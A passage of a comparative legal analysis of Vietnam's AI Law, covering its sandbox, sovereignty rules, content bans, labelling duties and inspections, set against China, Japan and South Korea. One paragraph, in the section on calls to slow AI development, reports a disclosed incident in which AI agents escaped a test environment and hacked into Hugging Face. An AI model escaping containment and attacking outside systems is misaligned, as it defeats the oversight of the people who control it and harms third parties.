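A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which the authorities may relax some legal duties. In Vietnam's sandbox, a company's certificate can waive, reduce or adjust particular duties during the trial. Afterwards, the authorities can consider the results when deciding whether to recognise a conformity assessment or relax the company's duties under the AI Law.

Decree 142 divides trials into three levels. Provincial authorities approve trials at the first two levels if they take place within one province, and ministries approve those that cover more than one. The third level is for systems with high data or security risks, such as those that process sensitive personal data or state secrets. Only the Ministry of Public Security can approve trials at this level.

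For example, a startup in Da Nang could apply to the city authorities to test a chatbot that answers general questions about public services. If the chatbot used patients' medical records, the startup would probably have to apply to the Ministry of Public Security. If the chatbot could directly threaten people's lives or health, the startup would also need liability insurance or a similar financial guarantee.

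In October 2026, Trần Anh Tú, deputy director of the AI department at the Ministry of Science and Technology, explained how Vietnamese companies can test generative AI in the sandbox (Viet Nam News, *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox*, 2026). The rules he described had been in force since May, though the headline implies that they were new.

Tú said that each certificate sets the trial's area, duration, scale, and safety and data protection requirements. Participants can get some relief from civil, criminal and administrative liability, but they must keep to the approved conditions. The certificate does not give them the right to launch the system after the trial.

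Japan's AI Promotion Act has no regulatory sandbox. It also imposes few duties that a company would need relief from, so part of Vietnam's support consists of exemptions from duties that Japan's act does not impose.

### Computing, language models and sovereignty

The AI Law has a chapter on infrastructure and "national AI sovereignty", roughly the country's ability to develop and control AI without depending on others. The state must invest in computing power, shared data and large language models for Vietnamese and ethnic minority languages, and offer them as public services. Under Decree 142, businesses can register to use the shared models, and those that share data can get bandwidth and computing capacity in return, according to VCI Legal.

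Most of Vietnam's measures to promote AI are still only planned. A draft national strategy in June set targets of 250,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI, and five Vietnamese-language models by 2030, according to Viet Nam News' *AI expected to contribute 6% of Việt Nam's GDP by 2030* (2026). The prime minister approved the final strategy on 28 August. Viet Nam News' *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026) reports targets of $5 billion in AI exports and a top-three rank in Southeast Asia for AI research and development, both by 2030. The same day, the ministry launched the AI portal and a national database of AI systems. These are more concrete, but they serve supervision as much as promotion.

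The chapter also restricts where some AI applications can run. Under Article 16 of Vietnam's law, important applications in essential sectors must run on national AI infrastructure if the prime minister puts them on a list. This list is separate from Decision 33, and the prime minister does not appear to have issued it yet. A hospital that used a foreign cloud service might have to move a listed application, though not necessarily to a government data centre, because the law's definition of national infrastructure includes facilities that companies pay for.

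A draft of Decree 142 required local operations, but the Government left this requirement out of the final version, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning local operations requirement in decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Japan's act shares some of these aims. It is meant to keep AI research and development capacity in Japan, describes AI as important for national security and directs the government to expand shared computing facilities and data sets. But it does not mention Japanese-language models or require certain applications to run on national infrastructure. The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) also discusses AI sovereignty, but it is party policy, not law.

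### Whether the duties undercut the support

Son's comparison with Japan depends on the idea that a country can promote AI strongly while imposing binding duties, which some companies doubt. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, wanted more time to prepare. In a statement quoted by Le, it said that otherwise the law "could deter market entry and limit the benefits of AI investment". Jonathan McHale, the association's vice president of digital trade, said that rushed implementation in the EU and South Korea had created uncertainty and made later clarifications necessary.

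The Business Software Alliance made a similar complaint about the rushed drafting. Both groups represent large American companies, and the statements Le quotes mostly concern timing rather than binding rules themselves.

Events partly support McHale. Viet An Law says that organisations with existing AI systems had until the end of June to submit a notice and a transition plan through the AI portal. The portal opened almost two months after that deadline.

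The Vietnamese companies that feared the high-risk criteria would cause delays and paperwork were reacting to a draft. The entries in Decision 33 are so specific that they have since removed much of the reason for concern. Many startups will still have to classify their systems, notify the ministry of medium-risk ones and label some content, none of which Japan's act requires.

Nguyen Duc Lam, the Hanoi policy adviser, urged startups to look beyond the risk categories to the law's support for small firms, pointing to the national infrastructure and database, training, and financial incentives from the AI fund. The AI Law promises all of these, but Lam spoke in March, three months before the government turned against creating the fund. In August, however, it approved a national training programme, according to Viet Nam News' *National programme on AI human resources development approved* (2026).

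For small firms, NATIF's grants are only a partial substitute. Medium-sized and large companies with enough data get priority in proposing projects, while smaller technology companies can take part by supplying the AI. For now, a Vietnamese startup can be more certain of its duties under the AI Law than of receiving any of the support.

### The ministry's answer to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 the ministry had to say whether Vietnam should slow down on AI. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for companies to improve their models more slowly, to allow time to make them safe. OpenAI had announced more independent evaluation of its work. In July it had disclosed that AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers.

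Viet Nam News' *Science ministry responds to global call to slow AI development* (2026) reports the answer from the institute where Son is deputy director. The institute said that one incident did not prove that AI in general was out of human control, and that Vietnam would keep benefiting from AI while strengthening safety and oversight in line with the risks. It cited the AI Law's requirement for human control and said that, even as systems become more autonomous, "legal liability does not shift to the machine".

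This fits Son's description of a law that both protects people and promotes industry. But the calls for a slowdown were mainly about the most powerful models, and Vietnam dropped its proposed duties for general-purpose models before passing the law. Its rules on human control and liability apply to people who supply or use AI systems in Vietnam and would do little to slow the development of a dangerous model abroad. Japan's act has no binding rules for such models either, though Godsoe and Terada report that a draft code of principles for advanced AI was open for public consultation.

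## Vietnam and China: control of content and official discretion

China holds providers of public generative AI responsible for what their systems produce and makes many of them file their services with the internet regulator. Vietnam's AI Law does not treat providers as publishers and mostly lets them assess the risk of their own systems. The two countries are more alike in what they forbid people to publish, but most of Vietnam's bans are in the Cybersecurity Law, which the National Assembly passed on the same day as the AI Law.

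### China's duties on content and training data

Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires anyone who provides or uses a public generative AI service to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of national values. It bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the country's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. It also bans "fake and harmful information" without defining the term. Other parts of the article, such as the duties to prevent discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property, resemble European rules.

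Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, so if a user gets a chatbot to write a banned pamphlet, the company is responsible too. Under Article 14, the provider must stop generating the material, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar steps, and report the matter to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law with its service, for example by restricting or closing their accounts, and keep records.

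When training a model, providers must also use lawful data sources and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must take effective measures to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. A regulator could use the word "objective" to challenge how a model treats political subjects. If people label the data by hand, the provider must write clear rules for them, train them and spot-check their work.

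Vietnam's AI Law sets data quality duties only for high-risk systems, though it bans everyone from training AI on data in breach of privacy, intellectual property or cybersecurity law.

### Security assessment and algorithm filing

Article 17 of China's Measures applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", roughly those that could influence public debate or move people to act together. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The Measures do not define the quoted phrase, so the regulator has room to decide which services the article covers.

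Providers had filed 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a regular notice of completed filings. Another 955 apps and features had registered with the regulator's local offices, the route for products that use a filed model instead of their own. Apps already on the market must display the model's name and the filing or registration number.

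The Measures describe this as a filing, not a licence, and do not expressly let the regulator refuse one. But it is hard to offer a service openly without a filing number. App stores have to ask developers whether their apps provide generative AI, and in November Apple added a page for these declarations, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the regulator can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice can mean blocking it.

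### China's rules for AI companions

On 15 July 2026, China began to apply binding rules to AI that imitates a human personality and maintains an emotional relationship with the user. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers must assess the safety of such a service before launch and send the assessment report to the provincial internet regulator. They must do both again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. They cannot offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and they must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. Customer service bots, question-answering tools and work assistants are exempt.

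The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, saw the draft as moving well beyond content control, towards harms such as addiction. The final rules cover these harms but keep the older content controls. They ban content that endangers national security or violates socialist values and, unlike the 2023 Measures, explicitly apply those values to training data.

Some companies withdrew products before the rules took effect. ByteDance and Alibaba announced that their chatbot apps, Doubao and Qwen, would switch off customised AI agents by 15 July, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). ByteDance cited product adjustments, but the timing suggests that the rules were at least part of the reason.

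Vietnam has no comparable rules for AI companions. Its AI Law bans exploiting the vulnerabilities of children, older people and other groups to cause harm, but it does not require time reminders or age checks.

### Vietnam's prohibited acts

Article 7 of the AI Law, as Vietnam's National Assembly passed it, contains six groups of prohibited acts:

- hijacking or exploiting AI systems to break the law or infringe people's rights
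- developing, providing or using AI for banned purposes, including harmful deception, exploitation of vulnerable people and dangerous fake content
- collecting or using data for AI illegally
- obstructing human control of an AI system
- hiding information that the law requires people to disclose, or removing compulsory labels
- using research or testing as a cover for illegal acts

The ban on fake content applies to material "capable of causing serious danger" to national security, social order or safety. Officials do not have to show that any harm occurred, and the law does not define "fake content" or "social order". Article 7 also bans using AI for anything that other laws prohibit, so a new ban in another law automatically extends to AI.

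The wording supports the view of lawyers Thu Minh Le and Alex Do, quoted by Le, that the prohibitions are deliberately broad. It gives officials more discretion than a closed list of banned products would.

It is less clear when an AI company is responsible for what its users make. Jeff Nijsse, a senior lecturer at RMIT University in Hanoi, told Le that systems that can produce political deepfakes or explicit images of people without their consent violate the prohibitions. Nguyen Duc Lam, the Hanoi policy adviser, thought that the user, not OpenAI, would be responsible for illegal content made with ChatGPT, as long as the deepfakes carried the correct labels.

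The wording of Vietnam's law favours Lam's reading. It bans developing or providing AI "for the following purposes", which suggests a general video tool is legal unless its maker intends a banned use. Vietnamese officials could still adopt Nijsse's stricter reading. In China, Article 9 of the Measures largely puts responsibility on the provider.

### The Cybersecurity Law

Vietnam's *Law on Cybersecurity 2025, No. 116/2025/QH15*, in force since July 2026, goes further on political content. It bans propaganda that distorts or defames the government, insults to the flag or historic figures, and historical distortion, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam approves new cybersecurity law with strict digital ID verification*. These bans apply whether or not anyone used AI. The law also bans the unlawful use of AI to imitate other people's videos, images or voices.

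Internet and social media companies must remove illegal content within 24 hours of an official request, or within six hours in urgent national security cases, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam strengthens protection of human, civil rights in cyberspace*. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, is in charge of much of this, while the Ministry of Science and Technology leads on the AI Law.

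An unlabeled satirical AI video of a Communist Party leader could breach the AI Law's transparency rules and perhaps the ban on dangerous fake content. A clear label would satisfy the transparency rules, but the authorities could still treat the video as defaming the government under the Cybersecurity Law.

Vietnam was punishing political deepfakes before either law took effect. In December 2025 a court sentenced Le Trung Khoa, a journalist based in Berlin, to 17 years in prison in his absence for posts against the state. Le reports that the indictment cited deepfakes of Party and government leaders.

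### Labelling in the four countries

A visible label shows the audience that AI made or changed the content. A machine-readable mark, usually hidden in the file's data, lets software detect this. China and Vietnam require both, South Korea gives companies more choice, and Japan's AI Promotion Act requires neither.

| Country | Who has the duty | Visible label | Machine-readable mark | Main exceptions |
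|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI services, online platforms and people who post content | Text, audio, images, video and virtual scenes that could confuse the public | Data in the file identifying the provider and the content | A user can ask for a version without a visible label |
| Vietnam | Providers for hidden marks, deployers for visible labels | Imitations of real people or events, and a notice on other misleading content, including text | Audio, images and video | Technical edits, translation and similar text work, internal use, research; flexible labels for films and art |
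| South Korea | Companies offering AI products or services | Realistic audio, images and video | An option for other AI output, if the company also tells the user | Flexible labels for art and creative works |
| Japan | Nobody under the AI Promotion Act | No duty | No duty | None needed |

China's system is the most extensive because it also gives duties to the platforms where people share content. Under the central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, a platform must check each file for a hidden mark. If it finds one, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no mark but the user declares that AI was involved, it must tell viewers that the content may be AI-generated. If it has only detected signs of AI, it must tell them that it suspects the content is AI-generated.

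People who post AI content in China must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. A provider can supply a file without a visible label, for example to a film studio that wants clean footage, if the user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling the file. The provider must then keep the logs for at least six months, and investigators could use them.

Vietnam's AI Law does not require platforms to scan uploads as China's rules do. It is also unclear about whether private individuals have labelling duties. The duties in Article 11 apply to deployers, a category that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-commercial purposes. But Article 15 requires users of medium-risk systems to follow the labelling rules, without explaining what they have to do.

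Decree 142 allows several kinds of label, including captions, on-screen notices and audio announcements, according to Digital Watch's *Vietnam introduces mandatory labels for AI-generated content*. People must be able to recognise the label before or while they view the content. In films, the label can appear in the opening or end credits. Correcting spelling, translating and summarising do not require a label if the original meaning stays the same.

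South Korea's labelling rules, in Article 31 of the AI Basic Act, apply to companies that offer AI products, so someone who only uses an image generator and posts the result has no labelling duty under the act.

### A public chatbot that also makes video

Suppose a company wants to launch a chatbot that answers questions and turns written prompts into realistic videos.

In China the chatbot would probably count as a service that can influence public opinion. If the company trained its own model, it would need a security assessment and an algorithm filing, which providers normally complete before a public launch. If it used a model that another company had already filed, it would register with the local internet regulator instead. The company would need a further safety assessment before launching a virtual girlfriend or boyfriend feature.

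The chatbot is not on the high-risk list in Vietnam's Decision 33, but it is medium-risk if it could confuse, influence or manipulate people who do not realise that they are dealing with AI. Atsumi & Sakai's *Key Highlights of the Decree Implementing the Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this test broad and suggests looking at whether a system can impersonate people, talks directly to users or serves the public. A chatbot that makes realistic videos could do all three, so it is probably medium-risk.

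The company then sends its self-declared notice through the AI portal, automatically gets an identification code, and can launch. Nam Dương explains in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?* that the company is legally responsible for the accuracy of its classification.

Unlike China's filing number, Vietnam's identification code does not mean that an official has reviewed the chatbot. In China, a problem with the filing could delay the launch, so a company has a strong reason to remove politically sensitive answers before anyone sees them. In Vietnam, officials normally step in after launch, through sample tests, requests for information or an order to suspend the system. Companies can therefore launch faster, including those with dangerous or misclassified products.

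Vietnamese companies may still censor their chatbots in advance because they fear the Cybersecurity Law. But the AI Law gives the ministry no routine way to check a chatbot's political answers before launch.

### Thao's argument about executive discretion

In MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam's AI Law signal a new model of AI governance*, Vy Ngo Nguyen Thao makes the fullest argument about official discretion. She argues that Vietnam borrowed the EU AI Act's structure and terms without the institutions behind them. The EU relies on detailed procedures and a specialised AI Office, while Vietnam relies on registration, supervision by the executive and rules that the Government writes later. By her count, 17 of the law's 35 articles leave details to the Government, which she calls "a deliberate strategy of administrative elasticity".

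Her count of 17 articles is correct, and Article 6, which lets the Government and ministries set conditions for AI in their own sectors, could make it 18. But eight of the 17 are about infrastructure, data and support for companies, including the AI fund and the sandbox. Leaving those details to the Government gives it more power over money and resources than over what people can say.

Article 7 is not among the 17 delegating articles and does not require the Government to define "social order" or "serious danger", so officials may have to interpret these terms case by case. Thao similarly warns that officials could interpret undefined terms in the prohibitions broadly, in combination with cybersecurity and national security law. These undefined terms are stronger evidence for her argument than the number of delegating articles.

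Decision 33 is evidence against it. The prime minister could have listed whole sectors as high-risk but chose 46 specific kinds of system, many with several conditions. None of them is a chatbot, a news service or a social media feed. The prime minister can still widen the list without the legislature's approval, but so far the Government has used its discretion to limit how widely the law's strictest duties apply.

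### Inspections and trade secrets

Article 28 of the AI Law requires companies to give inspectors technical files, logs, training data and other information needed to find the cause of a violation or incident or decide who was responsible. This duty applies at every risk level. China's Measures require providers to explain the sources and types of their training data, the rules for labelling it and how their algorithms work, and to give technical and data support. On paper, Vietnam's inspection power is at least as strong, because it expressly includes the training data itself.

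This may surprise a company that has read only the notification rules. Tilleke & Gibbins notes that those rules generally let a company leave raw training data out of its dossier.

Vietnam's AI Law limits what officials can demand. When companies explain how their systems work, they do not have to disclose source code, detailed algorithms or model parameters. Article 31 requires requests to be necessary and proportionate, a condition that China's Measures do not contain. It also requires officials to keep the information confidential. But it lists source code and algorithms among the things officials must protect, which implies that they may sometimes obtain them. The law does not create an independent body to decide whether a request goes too far.

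How inspectors will use these powers is still uncertain. Nong's *Novel provisions in the Law on Artificial Intelligence* finds that the law gives fairly little guidance on inspection and enforcement, and questions whether the authorities have enough expertise, money and coordination to supervise complex systems.

### The defence and security exemption

The AI Law exempts AI used exclusively for defence, security or ciphers. The Ministry of Public Security could therefore use a facial recognition system solely for state security without classifying it, notifying anyone or meeting the law's requirements for human control. If a city also used the system to manage traffic, the law should apply, because the system would no longer be used exclusively for security.

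Some systems that the law covers also receive less public scrutiny. The law firm Viet An Law says that AI used for the internal operations of Party, political, defence and security agencies is exempt from the duty to publish information on the portal.

These exemptions support Thao's concern about predictive policing and biometric systems. They do not show that Vietnam followed China, because the EU AI Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU Act still covers ordinary policing, however. In Vietnam, one ministry handles both policing and state security, so it may be harder to tell where the exemption ends.

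### Whether Vietnam copied China

Vietnam and China both ban content they see as a threat to the state, put ministries in charge instead of an independent regulator, and let officials interpret broad terms. Both are one-party states that restricted online speech before they regulated AI, so they could have arrived at similar rules separately.

A drafting document that cites Chinese rules, or distinctively Chinese wording, would be better evidence of copying. The AI Law does not mention services that can mobilise society, and it does not make AI providers responsible as producers of content. Article 4 requires people to comply with "Vietnamese cultural values", which recalls China's socialist values, but this is a general principle, and the law does not require companies to test their models against it.

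The wording of the labelling rules suggests that Vietnam drew on European law rather than Chinese law. Under Vietnam's law, labels on films and art must not obstruct the "display, performance, or enjoyment of the work", while under the EU Act they must not "hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". Thao does not claim that Vietnam copied China either.

Any influence of Chinese rules on Vietnam is more likely to appear in Vietnam's Cybersecurity Law than in its AI Law, because the Cybersecurity Law contains most of the bans on political content and the deadlines for removing such content. Even there, similar bans would not by themselves prove copying.
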